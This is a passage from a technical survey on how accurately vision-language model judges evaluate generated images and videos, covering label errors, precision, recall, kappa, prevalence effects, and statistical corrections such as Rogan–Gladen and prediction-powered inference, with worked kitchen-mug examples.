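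On the random version, false alarms nearly doubled for most models. The labels for cases like the parsley had changed from "yes" to "no", so calling it broccoli now counted as a false alarm instead of a correct answer.

Label errors also inflated the error count of a later method, *SpecLook* (2026), which makes VLMs answer faster. After a single look at the image, it gave 234 answers that were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous objects, and 56 were wrong.

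Label errors don't always change a ranking much. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled COCO's 5,000 validation images and found 40% more objects, mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together. Object detectors generally scored lower on the new labels, but their order stayed largely the same. One likely reason is that their original scores were far apart, ranging from 28.7% to 56.9%, whereas the top 12 models on POPE were within 1.4 points of each other. Ranking judges with similar scores therefore requires much cleaner labels than ranking judges with widely spread scores.

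### Borderline cases

Some labels are doubtful because the category is unclear. COCO's annotators sometimes counted a teddy bear as a bear and sometimes didn't. A written rule can settle such cases, as in SimWorlds, where an object that has fallen apart beyond recognition counts as absent. The human raters and the model judge need the same rule, or they will disagree even when they see the same thing.

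In other cases, the image may not show enough to decide whether an object is present. Neuhaus and Hein counted chairs partly hidden behind a tennis player as present, but if less of a chair shows, people may reasonably disagree. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people about each object, let them answer "can't solve", and kept the distribution of answers as a "soft label". The number of objects missing from COCO's annotations then depends heavily on the cut-offs used. It was 16,219 if a probability of 0.5 was enough to count an object, but only 2,685 if the probability had to be at least 0.8 and the object at least 40 pixels tall.

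A question about a feature outside the view has to specify whether it concerns the frame or the scene. If the camera has turned from the table to the window, the mug is absent from the frame but may still be on the table. *WindowsWorld* (2026), which uses a VLM to grade AI agents that operate a computer, found errors of this kind. The judge accepted steps that seemed to have succeeded when another window covered the actual result, and rejected completed steps when the result had disappeared from the screenshot.

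Raters need an "unclear" label because forcing them to choose between "present" and "absent" discards information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares a forced choice with a format in which raters select every answer they find reasonable. The forced choice captures less information when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A two-to-one vote for "present" could mean that one rater was careless or that the image is ambiguous.

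Treating "unclear" as "absent" also makes a judge stricter about required elements but more lenient about forbidden ones. The judge prompt in *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* lowers the score if a required element is "absent or unclear", so a blurry mug counts against the image when a mug is required. If a mug were forbidden, the same treatment would let a blurry one pass.

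If unclear cases have a separate label, researchers can leave them out of precision and recall and report how many there were. RePOPE's corrections leave between 2,684 and 2,774 of the 3,000 questions in each version. The number of unclear cases matters because removing them makes a test easier. That number also depends on the annotation template. On Gecko's skill-based prompts, "unsure" made up 2% to 4% of ratings when annotators used a scale, but 30% to 33% of answers when they responded to questions.

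### Labels from a second model

Labels from another VLM cost less than human labels, but scoring a judge against them measures how often the two models agree, which can differ widely from how often the judge is right. Suppose the judge and the labelling model each make ten errors on 100 yes/no questions, so the judge's true accuracy is 90%. The judge will appear to be 100% accurate if both models err on the same ten questions, and 80% accurate if they err on different ones. Models trained on similar pictures may well share errors. For example, both may report a mug on a kitchen table when there is none.

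Li and colleagues tried a related shortcut with SEEM, a model that divides an image into labelled regions. When they replaced COCO's labels with SEEM's on the adversarial version of POPE, the F1 of MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. MiniGPT-4 had beaten LLaVA under COCO's labels but now scored below it, even though LLaVA got its 66.4% by answering "yes" to more than 99% of the questions. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to SEEM's finer divisions, which make the questions harder. Mistakes by SEEM could also lower the score, and only human labels would make it possible to tell the two causes apart.

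Human review of a model's labels is less useful if reviewers see the model's answer first. Penquitt and colleagues compared raters who saw a proposed category with raters who didn't. For kitchen objects in COCO, seeing the proposal raised the average probability of the proposed category by 16.8 percentage points, but there was no such increase for street scenes from another dataset, KITTI. Reviewers can avoid this bias by labeling the image before they see the model's answer.

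## What accuracy, precision and recall reveal about invented and missing content

Once every frame has a label, a correct verdict counts as a true positive if the frame has a mug and a true negative if it doesn't. A wrong verdict counts as a miss (also called a false negative) if the frame has a mug and a false alarm (or false positive) if it doesn't.

The usual measures of a judge all come from these four counts, but they can rank the same two judges differently. The words "precision" and "recall" also cause confusion, because researchers use them for both a judge's mistakes and a generator's.

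### Seven measures from four counts

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 frames for a mug, and 200 of the frames contain one. The judge finds 90% of the mugs and correctly reports no mug in 90% of the other frames.

| | Verdict: present | Verdict: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the frame | 180 true positives | 20 misses | 200 |
| No mug in the frame | 80 false alarms | 720 true negatives | 800 |
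| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The next table gives seven measures for this judge and for a program that answers "absent" for every frame. *TP* is the number of true positives, *TN* the number of true negatives, *FA* the number of false alarms, and *M* the number of misses.

| Measure | Formula | The judge | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*TP* + *TN*) / all frames | 90% | 80% |
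| Precision | *TP* / (*TP* + *FA*) | 69% | undefined |
| Recall (sensitivity) | *TP* / (*TP* + *M*) | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | *TN* / (*TN* + *FA*) | 90% | 100% |
| F1 | 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FA* + *M*) | 78% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) | 0.72 | 0 |

The program scores 80% accuracy because most frames have no mug. Accuracy also doesn't show how unreliable the judge's "present" verdicts are. The judge is wrong on only 10% of the 800 frames without a mug, but those 80 errors make up almost a third of its "present" verdicts.

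F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on how the developer phrases the question. If the question were "is the table free of mugs?", the 720 true negatives would become true positives, and F1 would rise from 78% to 94% even if the judge made the same errors on the same images.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *pₒ* with the agreement *pₑ* expected by chance. The judge reports a mug in 26% of the frames, and the labels list one in 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on "present" in 0.26 × 0.20 = 5.2% of frames and on "absent" in 0.74 × 0.80 = 59.2%, or 64.4% in total. With an observed agreement of 0.900, kappa is (0.900 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.72. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of language-model judges, calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which is 0.18 here, "kappa deflation".

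### How prevalence changes the measures

Prevalence is the share of frames that really contain the feature, 20% in this example. Recall and specificity don't depend on it, because each describes only one kind of frame. Precision mixes both kinds. Medical statisticians call it the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, where π is the prevalence:

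Precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The same judge, with 90% recall and 90% specificity, gets these results on sets of 1,000 frames:

| Frames with a mug | True positives | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 90% | 69% | 78% | 0.72 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 90% | 32% | 47% | 0.43 |
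| 10 | 9 | 99 | 90% | 8% | 15% | 0.14 |

Accuracy stays at 90% as prevalence changes only because recall and specificity are equal. A precision figure means little without the prevalence, which here is the share of objects that are actually present. In *MACD* (2026), a study of errors by video models, a small Qwen model answered "yes" for 96% of the objects that were present but also for 40% of the absent ones, so its precision was only 55%. Those figures imply that about a third of the objects were present. If half had been, the same error rates would have given a precision of 71%.

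Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the labels are the same, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls the "kappa paradox". Suppose two raters look at 100 frames and each marks one as having no mug. If they pick the same frame, kappa is 1. If they pick different frames, they still agree on 98 of 100, but kappa falls to −0.01.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers who want to compare models should choose their judge by balanced accuracy. They start from Youden's *J*, a measure from medical testing:

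*J* = recall + specificity − 1

*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is also the fraction of a real difference between generators that appears in the judge's results. If two generators differ by 10 points in how often they draw a mug, the results from a judge with a *J* of 0.8 will differ by about 8 points. Balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1) / 2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order.

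In one of their cases, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 chatbot replies, 83 of which contained one.

| | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 85% | 32% | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 57% | 92% | 41% | 90% | 75% |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, although Judge A preserves more of any difference between two chatbots (a *J* of 0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

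Their argument applies to comparing rates. A developer filtering training images needs high precision instead, and Judge B would produce the cleaner set. The developer should measure precision at the prevalence of positives expected in use, because a test set in which half the images are positive would make either judge's precision look much higher.

*J* is also useful for choosing a threshold. Of the three thresholds tried earlier on the ten images of jumping pigs, 0.25 has the highest *J*, at 0.6, while 0.50 and 0.75 both have 0.4. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on one set of labelled examples and reporting the judge's quality on another, because a threshold tuned on the test examples will look better than it is.

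### Measuring the judge or the generator

So far, precision and recall have measured the judge, because the labels described what is in the image. When researchers instead compare the judge's verdicts with a reference scene, the two measures describe the generator. Low precision then suggests that the generator hallucinated content, and low recall suggests that it left content out.

Research on image captions already used precision and recall this way. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) describes the standard measures: the share of objects named in a caption that aren't in the photograph (one minus precision), and the share of the photograph's objects that the caption names (recall). A program can read the objects directly from the caption's words, but a judge has to find them in a generated image, and its mistakes affect the score.

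Suppose a world model generates 2,000 frames of a kitchen. According to the reference scene, a mug should be visible in 1,000 of them. The world model draws a mug in 900 of those frames and in 100 of the frames that shouldn't have one. Its true precision and true recall are both 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The judge has 95% recall and 80% specificity.

| | Frames | "Present" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference has a mug, generator drew it | 900 | 855 |
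| Reference has a mug, generator left it out | 100 | 20 |
| Reference has no mug, generator added one | 100 | 95 |
| Reference has no mug, generator drew none | 900 | 180 |

The judge reports a mug in 875 of the 1,000 frames that should have one, so the generator's recall appears to be 87.5%. It also reports 275 mugs in frames that shouldn't have any. The generator's apparent precision is therefore 875 / (875 + 275), or 76.1%. The drop from 90% comes entirely from the judge's errors.

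Of the 275 apparent hallucinations, 180 are false alarms, and that share grows as generators improve. If a better world model added a mug to only 10 frames instead of 100, the judge would still report about 208 hallucinations, fewer than 10 of them real. The true hallucination rate would fall from 10% to 1%, but the reported rate would fall only from 27.5% to 20.8%.

The judge's reports of omissions are also unreliable. It reports no mug in 125 frames that should have one. The generator left the mug out of 80 of these, and the judge overlooked it in the other 45. The judge also misses another 20 real omissions by reporting a mug that isn't there.

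*EVO-WAM* (2026) studies models that generate a video of a robot task together with the robot's movements. In one example, the instruction was to place a blue stapler on a scale. In the generated video, the stapler reached the scale, and the VLM judges accepted it. When a simulator carried out the same movements, the stapler stayed on the table. The judges had read the video correctly, but the study compares their verdicts with the simulator's outcome, so the acceptance counted as an error.

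Across 700 such videos, the judges' verdicts had a precision of 68.0% and a recall of 64.4%, measured against the simulator's results. The judges accepted 134 videos whose movements succeeded and 63 whose movements failed. These totals don't show how often a judge misread the video and how often the video itself was wrong. An added check of whether the movements matched the video rejected 48 of the 63 failures, but also 42 of the 134 successes.

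*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, divides the assessment of a generated robot video into two judgments, whether the task succeeds in the video and whether the video is faithful. It uses "outcome preservation" to mean that the video ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have.

### Running the judge on reference frames

A simple control helps separate the two sources of error. The researcher gives the judge the reference frames, such as the true next frames from a simulator, and asks the same questions. The simulator's record shows which frames contain a visible mug, so any wrong answer is an error by the judge.

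In the kitchen example, the judge would report a mug in 950 of the 1,000 reference frames that have one and in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. This gives a precision of 950 / 1,150 = 82.6% and a recall of 95%. A perfect generator would get the same scores, because its frames would match the reference. The world model's precision of 76.1% is therefore only 6.5 points below the best this judge could give.

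The control also supplies the two error rates needed for a correction, so it has to include frames both with and without the feature. An audit that checks only the judge's "present" verdicts can measure precision but not recall, because it leaves out the frames where the judge missed a mug.

*WorldGym* (2025), which uses a world model to test robot controllers, first checked GPT-4o as a judge on real videos of robots known to have succeeded or failed. The researchers counted false positives and false negatives separately. GPT-4o rarely mistook a failure for a success, an error that would have made a controller look better than it was.

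### Correcting the reported rate

If a researcher knows the judge's recall and specificity, simple algebra can remove the expected effect of its errors from a reported rate. The method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the observed rate as the sum of the true positives and the false alarms:

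Observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's *J*. In the kitchen example it is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. The researcher applies the formula separately to the frames that should have a mug and those that shouldn't:

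- **Reference has a mug:** (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.90
- **Reference has no mug:** (0.275 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.10

The generator therefore drew a mug in about 900 of the frames that needed one and about 100 that didn't, which recovers the true precision and recall of 90%. The formula corrects rates, so precision has to be recalculated from the corrected counts. Putting the reported precision of 76.1% into the formula would give a meaningless answer.

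Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity) and too low when it is above. For this judge, the threshold is 80%, where false alarms and misses cancel out on average.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The judge does better than chance.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this as a requirement that recall exceed the false-alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues note that the formula also works for a judge that does consistently worse than chance. It fails when the judge is equally likely to report a mug whether or not there is one, because the denominator is then zero.
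- **The labels are right.** Otherwise the measured recall and specificity describe agreement with a faulty annotator, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.
- **The error rates apply to the frames being corrected.** A judge measured on reference frames must make mistakes equally often on generated frames.
- **The errors depend only on whether the mug is there.** The judge must raise false alarms equally often whether or not the reference calls for a mug. This may fail if the judge has read the prompt and expects a mug, or if the generator tends to leave a mug-shaped smear where a mug should be.

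A broken assumption sometimes produces an impossible result. If the judge had reported a mug in only 15% of the frames that shouldn't have one, the corrected rate would be (0.15 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or −7%. A judge with 80% specificity should report a mug in at least 20% of frames even if the generator never draws one. Chance can explain a small shortfall, but a large one suggests that the error rates were measured on frames that were easier or harder than these. Researchers often set negative results to zero, which hides the problem from readers unless they also see the uncorrected rate.

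The formula also can't recover what a judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that looked for defects in conversations with automated transaction agents. The judge's recall was about 20%. If such a judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%. In one batch the judge reported no defects, although there were some, and the formula couldn't recover them. A VLM that never detects small mugs would cause the same problem.

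### When error rates don't carry over

Reference frames rarely contain the smeared or half-formed objects found in generated ones. This difference puts a judge's specificity most at risk, because the judge may report expected objects that aren't there.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency on 118 images from which they had removed an essential part of an object, such as the engines of an aeroplane. Ten VLMs recognised the part in 93% to 98% of the original images, but correctly reported that it wasn't visible in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the originals (98.3%) and lowest on the edited images (44.1%).

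Guo and colleagues chose these images to be difficult, so 44% isn't an estimate of specificity on typical generated frames. Two of the models did substantially better on an older benchmark, in which the missing objects were less essential to the scene. Still, the results show that a judge can pass a test on ordinary pictures and be unreliable when an object lacks a part it nearly always has, a mistake generators make.

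In the kitchen example, suppose the judge's specificity is 95% on the reference frames but 80% on the generated ones. The researcher has only the control, so they use 95% in the formula and get a corrected hallucination rate of (0.275 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 25%, although the true rate is 10%. The corrected precision is 79%, barely closer to the truth than the uncorrected 76.1%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be with real images. It used two AI judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that are difficult to classify, and corrected the result with the judges' error rates on four other image sets. The estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which set supplied the error rates. It was 48% with error rates measured against human labels for ImageNet-Hard itself, and direct human labelling gave 41%. The judges'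 recall also varied widely. Together they found about two thirds of the wrong labels in this part of ImageNet-Hard, but almost none in ImageNet-A, another difficult collection.

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of the generated frames. In *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a world model for robots, the judge agreed with the simulator's record of success or failure on 92.6% of 1,000 simulator videos, and with the majority of three annotators on 91.4% of 700 videos generated by the world model. The annotators labelled what each generated video showed, even when the simulator's version ended differently, so the world model's errors didn't count against the judge.

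Those figures are close partly because the researchers trained the judge on both kinds of video. An off-the-shelf judge may do worse on generated footage. In *RoboWorld* (2026), for example, a VLM scored about 100 generated robot videos roughly one point higher than people did, on a scale that goes up to 5.

### How uncertainty in the error rates widens the interval

A researcher can only estimate the judge's recall and specificity from a limited number of labelled frames, and any error in those estimates affects the corrected rate. A 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate should account for this uncertainty. The interval is calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

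Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which leads to this approximate margin on either side of the estimate:

Margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁ ) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

*p* is the observed rate in *n* generated frames, θ is the corrected rate, *R* is recall and *S* is specificity. The researcher measured specificity on *m*₀ labelled frames without the feature and recall on *m*₁ labelled frames with it. Because the formula divides by *J*, a weak judge widens the interval even if its error rates are known exactly.

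For the 1,000 kitchen frames that shouldn't have a mug, the uncorrected rate of 27.5% has a margin of error of only 2.8 points, but it is far above the true rate of 10%. The corrected estimate is 10%, and its margin of error depends on how many labelled frames the researcher used to measure the judge.

| Labelled frames without a mug | Labelled frames with a mug | Margin around the corrected 10% |
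|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±4.7 points |
| 168 | 32 | ±8.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±10.1 points |

The last two rows use 200 labels each. The uneven split follows Lee and colleagues, who recommend collecting a small pilot sample and then using more labels to estimate the error rate that adds most to the uncertainty. Few of these frames contain a mug, so false alarms matter much more than misses.

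Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in a simulation with 200 labels, 1,000 verdicts and a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except near the few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. On real chatbot comparisons, the corrected intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could separate only models with very different scores.

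Older intervals can be less reliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, and that several alternatives treat recall and specificity as known. Lee and colleagues use a later version that slightly adjusts the counts to work better with small samples.

Frames from the same video aren't independent. If a mug is missing from one frame, it is probably missing from the next, and the judge may repeat the same mistake. A thousand frames from 20 videos therefore contain much less information than a thousand unrelated images, and the formula above would make the interval too narrow.

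*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in a study of reviews of scientific papers, where many comparisons came from the same paper. The researchers used a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on new samples drawn from the existing data. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew whole papers instead of single comparisons and varied the judge's recall and specificity. A researcher could draw whole generated videos in the same way.

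### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine many verdicts with a few labels. It estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating recall from specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to get valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

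Suppose people label another 200 generated frames, drawn at random from those whose reference has no mug. They find a mug in 20 of them (10%), while the judge reports a mug in 55 (27.5%). On average, the judge's rate is 17.5 points too high. Subtracting this from its rate on the 1,000 unlabelled frames gives 27.5% − 17.5% = 10%.

A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

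Estimate = labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled frames − judge's rate on the labelled frames)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and with a weight of 0, the judge's reports are not used. Suppose the judge had reported a mug in 30% of the labelled frames but 27.5% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample would probably contain slightly too many frames with mugs, and PPI++ would lower the estimate a little. A good weight makes the estimate more precise, but *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains correct on average for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

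*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variances and the best weight, which is about 0.28 for the kitchen frames. The table applies these formulas to the same 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels.

| Method | Estimated hallucination rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 27.5% | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | ±8.0 points |
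| PPI | 10% | ±6.1 points |
| Labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 10% | ±3.7 points |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse here than using the labels alone. Rogan–Gladen uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge and ignores their direct evidence that 20 of the frames contain a mug. PPI++ does slightly better than the labels alone, but the 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate only as much as about 54 extra labels would. If the judge's specificity were 98% instead of 80%, the PPI++ margin of error would shrink to 2.5 points, and the verdicts would help as much as about 370 extra labels.

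Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%. At 85%, the correction helps only when the true rate is near 50%, while at 90% it helps for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

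The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that its labels don't have to come from generated frames. A simulator can easily supply thousands of labelled reference frames, and with enough of them the margin in the kitchen example falls to 3.7 points without any human labelling. That matches PPI++, but only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on reference frames and generated ones. A small labelled sample of generated frames can test whether it does.

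PPI has the opposite weakness, because its labelled frames must resemble the frames being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the prevalence changes, even if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The 17.5-point correction came from frames that shouldn't have a mug. If the researcher subtracted it from the 87.5% observed in frames that should have one, the result would be 70% instead of 90%. Each group of frames and each generator therefore needs its own labels.

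### Comparing generators and reporting the result

Measuring the judge once and using the same correction for every generator works only if the judge reads all of their images equally well. In the example where the researcher used too high a specificity, the corrected hallucination rate was 25% instead of 10%. Suppose a second generator also has a true rate of 10%, but the judge reads its frames as well as the reference frames. Its rate would be correctly estimated at 10%, so two equally good generators would appear to be 15 points apart.

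Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with text answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers (a *J* of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09).

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
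| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its interval was still entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

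Fiedler recommends that every report state whether the scores are corrected, how many labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from each model separately. The report should also give the judge's recall, specificity and *J*, all with confidence intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. A comparison of two models should also include the difference in *J* between them. If *J* is low or clearly differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for a method that gives a better-looking result.

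A small difference in *J* doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either. On mathematics questions, the true difference between the same two models was 0.3 points, and the interval for their difference in *J* included zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

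## How often judges agree with labels, and when that agreement declines

In studies from 2026, VLM judges agreed with people on 80% to 98% of yes/no checks of generated images. The studies' questions, images and measures differ too much to rank the judges by these figures. The same judge can also agree with people less often as generators improve, or when developers train a generator on its verdicts.

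### Agreement on single checks

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on images whose prompts require knowledge of the world. For example, a generator has to get the optics right to satisfy the prompt "a convex lens converges parallel light rays". The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, received the prompt, the image and a checklist with hints about the relevant facts. It marked each checklist item pass or fail, and people labelled the same items for 480 images from six generators.

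The judge matched the human labels on 94.5% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The researchers also report how well it found failures, with a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 80.2%. Together, these figures imply roughly the following counts for every 1,000 items:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 780 | 14 | 794 |
| People: fail | 41 | 165 | 206 |
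| Total | 821 | 179 | 1,000 |

The judge missed one failure in five but rarely rejected a correct item, so its errors favoured the generators. A program that passed every item would have matched the labels 79% of the time. If "pass" were the positive case, as "present" is in the mug examples, the judge's recall would be about 98% and its specificity about 80%.

An image passes only if it passes every required item, so a single wrong verdict can change its result. Agreement on whole images fell to 88.1%, with a kappa of 0.76. In a subset that the researchers examined more closely, images had about six required items each. If item errors were independent and each one changed the image's result, agreement would be about 72%. The actual figure is probably higher because errors cluster in the same images, and because an error makes no difference if the image has correctly failed another item.

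The judge did better on 50 images from more open-ended prompts, where it agreed with people on 98.4% of the required items. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the items people marked as failed.

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied generators that combine several reference pictures, for instance a hairstyle from one photograph and an outfit from another. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a yes/no checklist for each task. Five people then made 5,924 checklist decisions on 800 images from four generators, without knowing which generator made each one. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and compared four judges with it.

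| Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.3% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 0.62 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 84.9% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 0.47 |

The first three are proprietary models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and the fourth is an open model from Alibaba. The annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88), so most of the judges' disagreements with the labels are probably errors by the judges.

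Smaller open models can do well on simpler questions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Is Not Layout* that image generators tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. Given "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", they usually draw the cat on the left. To choose a judge for a benchmark of this tendency, the researchers had experts label 2,400 images, 400 for each of the benchmark's six measures. The experts chose one of two possible outcomes for each image, such as cat left or dog left, or marked it as invalid.

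The table shows how four open judges compared with the experts on two of the measures. The first is 0 if the first-named object appears on each side equally often, and 100 if it always appears on the same side. The second is the share of valid images with the correct layout when the prompt's word order is misleading. For example, a prompt may mention the 3 on a clock face before the 9, although the 9 belongs on the left.

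| Labels from | Cohen's kappa | Side preference | Correct despite misleading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 90.3 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 | 94.2 | 12.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 | 90.2 | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.62 | 97.1 | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1-7B | 0.47 | 54.9 | 23.8% |

Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B, which had the highest kappa. InternVL3-8B was closer to the experts on side preference, but it would have counted more than twice as many correct layouts as the generators produced. A single kappa for the whole test doesn't show which of a benchmark's results a judge will distort.

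### Agreement on scores

Other studies compare a judge's numerical scores with human ratings. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of requests that need specialised or recent knowledge, such as the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, scores up to nine aspects of each image and averages the scores. On 500 prompt-image pairs, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with human ratings. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

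Judges agreed with labels most often on prompts about objects, where most errors were missing attributes that are easy to notice. They agreed less often on prompts that required rendered text and precise layouts, such as a timeline of Chinese dynasties, where a single malformed character can matter.

*ImagenWorld* also compared its judge with individual people. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated images from 14 generators on four criteria, using a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, and the judge's ratings with averages of two people's ratings. The last column shows how far the judge's ratings were above or below the human ones, with ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 1.

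| Criterion | Person and two others | Judge and two people | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The judge did slightly better than a single person on the first three criteria and slightly worse on visual defects. It was too lenient about defects such as unreadable text and distorted edges, by about a quarter of a point on the original scale, and too strict about relevance by a similar amount.

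The judge's correlation of 0.70 is higher than the 0.67 for one person, whose ratings include personal taste and occasional carelessness. The average of three people would be harder to match, so this result doesn't make the judge better than human raters in general.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

| Study | Judge | What the judge decided | Images or decisions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
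| Yu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Pass or fail for one item | 480 images | 94.5%, kappa 0.82 |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Pass or fail for the whole image | 480 images | 88.1%, kappa 0.76 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini-3-Pro | Yes or no for one item | 5,924 decisions | 85.3%, kappa 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | One of three labels | 2,400 images | kappa 0.81 |
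| Wang and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | Average of several scores | 500 images | Spearman 0.87 |
| *ImagenWorld* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ratings on four criteria | 14 generators | Spearman 0.57–0.70 |

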